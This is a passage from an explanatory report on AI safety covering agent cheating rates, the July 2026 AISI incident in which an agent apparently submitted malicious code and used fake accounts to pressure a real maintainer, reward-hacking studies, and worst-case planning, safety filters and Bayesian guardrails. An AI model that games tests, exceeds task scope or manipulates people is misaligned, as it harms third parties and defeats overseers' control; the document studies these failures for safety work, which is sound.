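The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

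| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates are not comparable with those in *ImpossibleBench*, where honest work always received a failing grade. But they show that an agent can be capable without cheating often, since the model at the top of the table cheated in fewer than one run in 100.

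The test results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) don't show which kind of failure occurred. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent thought nobody needed the file, this was a world-model error. If it knew the file was in use and the instructions asked only for free space, the instructions had a gap. If the instructions protected other teams' files, neither label fits. The table would count all three cases the same way.

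### The AISI replay experiment

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test one of these explanations directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

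*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. On the face of it, this was a world-model error in which the agent wrongly expected to affect only simulated people.

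In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the agent's information. Because a model can take in only so much text, software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work on long tasks with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. The agent resumed from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

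Corrections about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. After about four corrections, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. If a false belief had caused the attack, the corrections should have stopped it.

This rules out the simplest version of the world-model explanation, in which the agent attacked because it lacked the information that its target was real. It does not prove that the agent believed this information while it was working. The answers came from separate questioning, and in some runs Mythos 5 kept describing the maintainer as simulated after the summary had contradicted this. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after each turn, Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as the task went on.

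Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of invalid argument across the models they tested, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect. If they are right, the agent may still have had a false belief, but more evidence would not reliably correct it.

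### A known rule that the agent does not follow

None of this establishes a specification gap, because Mythos 5 classified the attack as out of scope when asked. An agent may break a rule even when it can identify the violation, which is a third kind of failure.

This failure could not happen at the chemical plant, because the planner could not carry out a plan that the safety check rejected. A language-model agent's rules are often only text in its instructions, and unless its developers add a separate check, nothing blocks a plan that breaks them. In the inequality for the chance of harm, a run in which the agent carries out such a plan counts under "specification violated", even if the agent predicted the violation correctly.

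AISI's instructions may also have had a gap, since they did not specifically rule out social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Cyber Daily reported that AISI had not thought an explicit ban clearly necessary for models with alignment training, and that it had also configured the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Järviniemi and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by adding a section to the summary that explicitly told the agent not to attack. With this section and the 16 earlier edits, the agent continued in three of 25 runs.

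An explicit prohibition thus stopped the attack in 22 runs, while information about the target had stopped it in none. This is consistent with a gap in the instructions, but also with an agent that knows an action is out of scope and gives this little weight until someone states the rule explicitly. The other three runs come closest to a clear case of an agent not following a rule it knew. Even these are not entirely clear, because the summary containing the prohibition contradicted it elsewhere, and testers would usually put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's instructions.

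Less dramatic tasks provide similar evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while citing those instructions in their reasoning. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated with no example to copy, which is consistent with a gap in the stated rule. But most agents also copied a teammate's cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

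Asking an agent whether it knows a rule is unreliable. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, when a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they called it wrong in fewer than half of their replies. In the other replies, the models may not have recognised the rule, or may have recognised it and defended themselves.

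Agents' stated reasons for stopping can be as informative as those for continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model held back, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
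|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5's restraint seems to have depended on the attack being difficult, so it might not last where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's record is better evidence that it follows the rule, although the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. They might behave differently without that suspicion.

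In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have accurately predicted that no real person would be harmed. The attacks were still outside its assigned task, so a correct world model and a clear limit on scope were not enough to prevent them.

Clearer wording helps with this third failure, as the explicit prohibition did, but neither better predictions nor a more complete rule will reliably fix it. Something other than the agent also has to enforce the rule. AISI has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

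## Planning for the worst case over a set of world models

The chemical plant already enforces its rule from outside the planner, but the safety check relied on a single wind forecast, which was wrong, so it let plan B through. In worst-case planning, engineers give the planner a set of world models, and the planner scores each plan by its worst result under any of them.

### A game against nature

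Researchers worked out the basic method in the early 2000s for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Those transition probabilities are the world model, and engineers usually estimate them from past data. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) both start from the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates.

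Their solution replaces each estimate with a set. For every state s and action a, P(s, a) contains all the probability distributions over next states that fit the data well enough. A policy's score is the lowest expected total reward that any choice from these sets can produce, and the planner picks the policy with the highest such score:

**max over policies π of ( min over models p in the set of the expected total reward of π under p ).**

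This is a game in which the planner picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, then picks the dynamics that are worst for it. The planner can solve the game by working backwards from the last step, where the value of a state is just its final reward. At each earlier step t, the value of a state is

V_t(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[ r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) ] ),

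where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. For each action, the planner finds the distribution that makes the future look worst, and then takes the action whose worst future looks best.

The backward calculation needs a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that nature's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices later. This can be too pessimistic. At the plant, nature could use one wind model in the morning and a different one in the afternoon, although at most one of them is right. The conference version of the later paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, explains why planners accept this. The game in which nature must choose once and stick to it seems hard to solve, while the game in which it can choose again at each step takes little more computation than ordinary planning. The answer to the second game is also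 conservative, because extra freedom can only help the opponent.

The same logic works for a safety check. The check calculates the plan's highest chance of breaking the rule under any model in the set, instead of its lowest reward, and rejects the plan if that chance is 1% or more.

If the true dynamics are in the set, a plan's true chance of breaking the rule can't exceed its highest chance under any model in the set, so it is below 1% for every plan that passes. This holds for all plans at once, so even a very long search can't find a plan that is more likely to break the rule in reality than in the worst model.

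Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the true model is outside the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a history of observations to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, 1 − β. Suppose β is 5% and the plant's limit on the chance of a violation is 1%. The chance of a violation is below 1% in the 95% of cases where the region contains the true parameters, but it has no bound in the other 5%. The overall chance could therefore be almost 6%, with five of those six percentage points coming from cases where the region misses the true parameters.

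### Penalties for unfamiliar predictions

Searching a set of neural networks for the worst case is much harder than searching a table of probabilities. In 2020, two methods approximated the worst case for policies that learn only from a fixed set of recordings.

*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step. The planner optimises r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the world model's error for that state and action, and λ scales the penalty. If λ is large enough and u is never below the true error, the penalised total reward is never higher than the true total, so the planner can use it as a worst-case score without searching for the worst model. The penalty is small for policies that stay where the model is accurate, and *MOPO* proves that its policy does about as well as the best of those.

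*MOReL* (2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown, according to how accurate the model is on them. If a simulated agent reaches an unknown pair, it receives a large negative reward and goes to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with proximal policy optimization, a training algorithm, for use on real robots. However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, which is a weakness when the goal is safety.

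### A filter that treats unpredictable moves as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that uses a hard boundary. The filter checks each movement that a person or program proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous.

The world model compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts the next one. The safety specification is a failure classifier, a small network trained on labelled recordings to label latent states safe or unsafe. Seo and colleagues use both to train a safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from a given state even if it does its best to avoid failing. If a proposed movement leads to a state whose value is too low, the filter substitutes the safest movement it can find.

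An earlier version of the filter stopped there, and it had a serious flaw. Seo and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a simulated car whose training recordings never showed it entering a certain hazard. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped out of the hazard to a safe place, so the filter would have rated the manoeuvre as safe.

UNISafe adds an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data to predict the next latent state. The physical robot uses five. Their predictions tend to match where recordings are plentiful and differ where there are few or none. If they differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the movement as a failure, as if the classifier had labelled the result unsafe. Seo and colleagues measure disagreement about the movement rather than how unusual the predicted state looks, because the state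 after an imaginary jump to safety looks ordinary. They also subtract the randomness that each network predicts on its own. For example, if all five networks predict the same odds for a coin toss, the measured disagreement is zero even though the outcome is uncertain.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings held back from training, 30 of them for the main physical test. For each recording, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. A standard statistical argument shows that a new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar movements but not how many wrong predictions fall below the threshold, because the held-back recordings contain no unfamiliar failures to measure that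 with.

Seo and colleagues tested this with the block-tower game Jenga, in which a robot arm had to pull a block out of a tower and place it on top without a collapse. The training data consisted of 720 recordings, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had brought the tower down, this time with a filter switched on. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe, even though they had set the older filter to intervene at a higher safety value to make up for its overconfidence.

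This is a large effect in a favourable setting. Every replay was heading for a collapse, so the test favours filters that intervene and doesn't measure whether the robot still completes its task. A more balanced test uses 1,000 starting positions in a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
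| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Failure classifier only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

On the same task, Seo and colleagues trained a policy with a MOPO-style penalty and no filter, and it failed 63% of the time. With UNISafe filtering its actions, the failure rate fell to 26%, though a third of the attempts ran out of time.

### When all the models are wrong together

Five networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same error, so we can't assume that the set contains the true dynamics.

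Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found this in the kind of world model that UNISafe uses. In four simulated movement tasks, they had the model predict 50 steps ahead and compared its predictions with the simulator's results for the same actions. From unfamiliar starting points, the ensemble's disagreement began high but soon dropped to normal levels, while errors in the predicted body positions kept accumulating. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations that were common in training, whether or not the real system would have gone there. Berger and colleagues base this explanation on plots of the predicted paths and call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. The mismatch between disagreement and error is better established, since they measured it across five training runs per task. The model also overestimated rewards, so the drift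 may favour the plans a planner would pick.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives a simpler case. A simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any training recording. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car reached the patch, because every network had been trained on the same recordings of a slower car. UNISafe did not intervene in time, and the car hit an obstacle.

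Cao and Bansal correct the safety estimate while the robot is running. When a new camera image arrives, their filter converts it into a latent state and measures how far it is from the state the world model predicted. Recent errors set a radius, which grows when errors exceed it too often and shrinks when they stay within it. For the next proposed movement, the filter searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, and intervenes if that value is too low. The worst case is taken over latent states instead of dynamics. On the slippery patch, the error jumped at once, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

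The method also worked on a physical arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When Cao and Bansal fed the system delayed camera images, the method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. UNISafe did well when the arm threw the tomato with sudden force, which its ensemble could detect as unfamiliar. In a simulated task with disturbed predictions, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled.

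These test results are better evidence for the method than its theorem is. The theorem bounds the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the physical robot, that bound is 45% plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter has no formal safety guarantee. The filter also can't react until it detects an error, so it can't prevent harm from the first wrong prediction.

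### Three wind models at the plant

Suppose the engineers at the chemical plant replace their wind model with a set of three, one of which is correct. The planner now checks each plan against all three.

| Plan | Value | Wind model 1 | Wind model 2 | Wind model 3 (correct) | Worst case | Result | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | passes | 0.1% |
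| B | 100 | 0.2% | 4% | 30% | 30% | rejected | 30% |
| C | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | passes | 100% |
| D | 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | passes | 20% |

Worst-case planning correctly rejects plan B, but the planner then chooses plan C, as it did in the true-dynamics test, instead of the safe plan A.

The guarantee was correct, because plan C has no chance of breaking the rule. Adding a hundred more wind models would not change this, because the rule covers only gas X. For the same reason, plan D would pass even if the engineers added a model in which the tank leaks.

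A larger set of models can make the result worse. Suppose a cautious engineer adds a fourth wind model in which plan A breaks the rule 1.2% of the time. The check now rejects plan A as well, leaving only plans C and D, which are both dangerous. Worst-case planning raises the estimated risk of plans that emit gas X, but not of plans whose harm the rule leaves out.

The max-min formula has this limit because its minimum ranges over the transition probabilities p, while the reward r is the same for every p. Iyengar lets the reward depend on the uncertain next state, but the function that assigns rewards to outcomes is fixed, as are the costs in Nilim and El Ghaoui's version. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a defence for the prediction stage, not the evaluation stage. A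 planner can also take the worst case over a set of rewards or rules, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does, but that set is separate from the set of world models, and someone has to supply it.

Worst-case planning over dynamics therefore bounds the chance that a plan violates the specification, which is only the first term in the inequality for the chance of harm. The method does not estimate the second term, the chance of harm with the specification satisfied, which is 100% for plan C.

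### Why a specification gap causes no surprise

The two kinds of failure also leave different evidence. If the wind model predicts 1 ppm at the fence and the monitor reads 7 ppm, the engineers know the model is wrong. They can widen the set, collect more data or stop the plant. Cao and Bansal's filter does this automatically many times a second.

When the plant carries out plan C, the monitor reads zero, as the model predicted, so the reading gives no sign of a problem. The data also make the planner more confident, because each accurate prediction lets the engineers discard wind models that fit less well. The same would happen on the robot. Cao and Bansal's error signal compares a predicted latent state with an observed one and doesn't test the failure classifier. If the classifier labels a harmful state as safe, and the robot arrives there exactly as predicted, the error is small and the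 filter becomes less conservative.

This asymmetry has exceptions. Plan D depends on a false prediction about the tank, but if nobody measures gas Y, no observation will contradict it. The same is true of a latent state that leaves out a hazard. A wrong prediction can also go unnoticed because the planner has never acted on it. By the time plan B produces a surprising reading, someone at the fence may already be hurt.

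People can also discover a specification gap, but only by judging the outcome. Neighbours with headaches can complain, and a doctor can trace the illness to gas Y. A learned specification can likewise turn out to be wrong when compared with a new human label. Such evidence arrives less often than evidence of model error. The robot with the dustpan compared its predictions with camera images 15 times a second without human help, whereas a judgement about harm requires a person to look at what happened and understand it.

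### Staying close to familiar behaviour

One of Seo and colleagues' results seems to contradict the argument so far. They trained filters for a simulated car on 1,000 recordings of safe driving, none of which included a crash. The filter that didn't account for uncertainty was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, while UNISafe reached 84%. UNISafe recognised many unsafe states even though its training data had never labelled any as unsafe, so it seems to have repaired a gap in the safety specification.

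UNISafe could do this because no recording entered the dangerous area, so the states inside it were also unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for harm. In the same simulation, the area beyond the edge of the map was unfamiliar but safe, so Seo and colleagues had to switch off the penalty there by hand to stop the filter from rejecting good escape routes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* when familiarity helps. They call the stated reward a proxy because it stands in for a true reward that nobody has written down. Designers usually choose a proxy that works for ordinary behaviour, which the paper formalises as a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of a "base policy", such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the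 base policy.

They prove a lower bound on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

**true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ).**

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy reaches each state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

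Suppose a plant's company value has a correlation of 0.8 with its true value on ordinary days. If a new plan has the plant do every day what it used to do every second day, the ratio is 2, χ² is 1, and the deduction is 0.6 standard deviations. If the plan has it do every day what it used to do one day in 100, such as venting gas Y, χ² is 99 and the deduction is about 6 standard deviations. The plan would then have to look about six standard deviations better than normal before the bound guaranteed any improvement. If the plant has never vented gas Y, the bound gives no guarantee.

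Laidlaw and colleagues used this to train policies in simulations, penalizing departures from the base policy. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without the penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck. The pandemic proxy left out the political consequences of some decisions, and the diabetes proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

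| Task | Base policy | Proxy without the penalty | Proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty turned a disastrous result into an improvement in all three tasks, though in the pandemic task the improvement was only about a ninth of the possible gain. These results are also best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and an engineer who has only the proxy can't tell which strength that is.

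In the diabetes task, a policy could give slightly less insulin than usual each time and still leave patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only unusual actions left the patients no better off than the base policy did. The penalty in the table also counts the states that the actions lead to.

None of this is worst-case planning over dynamics. The policies were trained and tested in the same simulators, so there was no world-model error to guard against. Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish the problem they study, a wrong reward, from the gaps in data that hamper methods learning from a fixed dataset. The two problems are easy to confuse because MOPO, MOReL and UNISafe estimate model error by how unfamiliar a situation is, so they also keep the planner near familiar behaviour.

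A perfect world model would separate the two effects. The set of possible dynamics would shrink to a single member, and the uncertainty penalty would fall to zero. *MOPO* describes this limit as recovering the optimal policy, meaning the policy that is optimal for the stated reward, which at the plant is plan C. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would remain, because it depends on what the plant used to do, not on how well anyone can predict the results.

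Any protection that uncertainty gives against a specification gap therefore fades as the world model improves. When Seo and colleagues added 500 random drives to the car's training data, some of them ending in crashes, the filter without uncertainty caught up with UNISafe, and both reached 97%. It caught up because the crashes in the new data were labeled. At the plant, recordings of gas Y releases would make the releases familiar and predictable to the world model, but would not label them as harmful.

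Staying near past behaviour protects people only if that behaviour was acceptable. If the plant has always vented gas Y, plan C is the familiar choice, so a penalty for departing from routine would favour it over plan A.

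## Planning with uncertainty about what counts as harm

Taking the worst case over several definitions of harm would block plan C at the chemical plant if one of the definitions covered gas Y. Whether this approach works therefore depends largely on where the definitions come from.

### The Bayesian oracle

The worst-case check at the plant treated its three wind models as equally credible, so a single implausible model could have blocked a safe plan. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead weight each model, which they call a theory, by how well it explains the data.

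A theory τ gives a probability for every possible set of observations D, and a chance of harm for every action. Bayes' rule then gives

**P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),**

where the prior P(τ) is the theory's plausibility before any data, and the posterior P(τ | D) is its plausibility afterwards.

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each action, the planner finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. This theory is cautious but still plausible. After enough data, the chance of harm under it is at least as high as the true chance. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

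The second result drops the independence assumption, which usually fails because a planner's own actions affect what it observes. The planner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The safety check uses the highest chance of harm under any theory the planner keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true chance of harm for any action. With ten equally plausible wind models, for example, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%.

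Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. They also assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the posteriors with neural networks, and they list as an open problem the risk that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

The researchers tested the idea on a game with ten slot machines that can explode. The agent can see each machine's ten yes-or-no features, but not the list of which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally plausible at the start. A machine's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and single payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. A machine explodes and ends the game if it pays out more than a threshold, which the researchers set at the average payout they expected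 from the best machine. The most profitable machines are therefore also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 plays, and a guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit.

Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and blocked almost every machine, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few machines and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the chance of harm over all the theories. A 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%, which is presumably so low that the agent could do almost nothing.

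Even a guardrail that used the true theory let the agent die often when the limit was 10%, because the limit applies to each play. Over 25 plays, a 10% chance of an explosion on each play gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Where the definition of harm comes in

In the slot-machine game, harm is a payout above the threshold. All 1,024 theories share this definition, so the experiment tests uncertainty about payouts, not about what counts as harm.

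The theorems are more general, since harm is a yes-or-no variable that each theory can connect to events in its own way. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has already specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the posterior covers the possible interpretations. They also need a process that produces data about harm, but leave building one to future work.

Without such data, the posterior can't determine what harm means. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything the plant measures, but only one of them counts illness from gas Y as harm. Each new observation multiplies both posteriors by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior. Bengio and colleagues make this point about harm and a record of harm, which can differ when a planner can tamper with the record. The simpler theorem excludes such pairs by requiring any two theories to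 predict different observations.

The second theorem allows them, and in that case the cautious check has an advantage over averaging. Suppose the theory that counts gas Y as harm has a posterior of 0.5%, and the plant's limit on the chance of harm is 1%. Averaging puts plan C's chance of harm at about 0.5%, so the plan passes. A cautious check with α at 0.1% keeps the minority theory, under which plan C is certain to do harm, and rejects the plan. But a definition of harm that nobody included has a posterior of zero, so no value of α will make the check include it.

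### A harm event in ordinary language

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) used the Bayesian approach in a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The system's posterior favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further and explains how such a system would handle a definition of harm.

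The design centers on a Predictor, a neural network trained to estimate the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The designers write the harmful event H as one of these statements. The paper's examples include the system meaningfully reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and a given number of a chatbot's users suffering severe mental harm. Before the system releases an output, a guardrail compares the Predictor's probability of H if the output is released with the probability if the output is withheld. The guardrail blocks the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount or more.

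Ordinary language is ambiguous, so the design requires what the paper calls semantic coverage. The Predictor must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically exclude it. A dangerous reading then raises the estimated probability of harm even if it is not the most likely reading. Suppose the chance of H is 0.1% if the plant does nothing, and there is a 10% chance that H covers what plan C does. Approving plan C raises the probability of H to about 10%. The odds rise about 110-fold and the log-odds by 4.7, so a guardrail with any reasonably strict threshold would block the plan.

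A broad description of a harmful event can also cover hazards that its writers never thought of. "People living near the plant fall ill because of it" covers gas Y without naming it. Whether plan C is harmful then depends on whether gas Y makes people ill, which hospital records or toxicology studies can help to answer. The broad wording has turned part of a specification gap into a question for the world model. Such data would not help with the plant's actual rule, a reading over 5 ppm of gas X at the fence, because no interpretation of that rule includes gas Y.

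Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and do not claim to know the answer. They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H, so it does not push the Predictor to exploit flaws in H.

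That is a good reason not to expect the Predictor itself to exploit H. It does not apply to a planner whose proposals the guardrail screens, and the design allows that planner to be an untrusted agent. If the agent searches for the most valuable plan that passes the guardrail, the search will favour plans that benefit from gaps in H, as it did at the plant.

The paper's main theorem does not cover such gaps either. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that, even with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of H too far under the ideal posterior. If H leaves out gas Y, a Predictor that lets plan C through is not dangerous in this sense. The paper also leaves open whether the ideal posterior, which is based on a finite dataset, would identify the relevant hazards.

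### The stated reward as evidence

A system can also be uncertain about a rule that looks precise. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention. If it optimises the reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

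Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are good, though not perfect, at choosing rewards for the maps they have in mind. Let w̃ be the stated reward and w the intended one, each a list of weights for the types of terrain. Then

**P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β × the reward under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map ),**

where β sets how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over w. Alice's reward keeps the robot off the grass, which would be a poor choice if she wanted it on the grass, so the posterior favours a low weight for grass. But the training map has no lava. The lava weight is always multiplied by zero, and every possible value of it explains Alice's choice equally well. The posterior for lava is just the prior, so the robot has learned nothing about whether Alice would mind.

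The robot then samples rewards from this posterior and picks the route whose worst score is highest. Suppose each step loses 1 point, the direct route takes five steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes nine. Alice's reward, taken literally, gives −5 for the direct route and −9 for the detour. If the sampled lava weights are −20, 0 and +20, the direct route scores −25, −5 or +15, while the detour always scores −9. The direct route's worst score is −25, so the robot takes the detour.

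Worst-case planning over rewards, unlike worst-case planning over dynamics, requires the candidates to have a common zero point. Adding a constant to every route's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which route that reward favours, but it can change which reward is the worst case. In the paper's preliminary tests, giving the robot's average behaviour on the training map a score of zero under every candidate worked best.

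On test maps with 5% lava, the robot entered lava less often with this method than when it followed the stated reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. The method did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier for dirt, grass and targets, which could mistake lava for a target.

A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about new things, which would add information the stated reward lacks. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the intended one.

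At the plant, inverse reward design would help if the engineers wrote their rule for a site without gas Y. The omission of gas Y from the rule would then give no evidence about whether releasing it is acceptable, so a cautious planner would avoid releasing it. If the engineers had a site with gas Y in mind, and following their rule there meant venting the gas, the planner would take the omission as evidence that they approved of venting. The method protects against hazards that were absent from the site the designers had in mind, but it can make matters worse if a hazard was present and they misjudged it.

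### Ensembles of reward models

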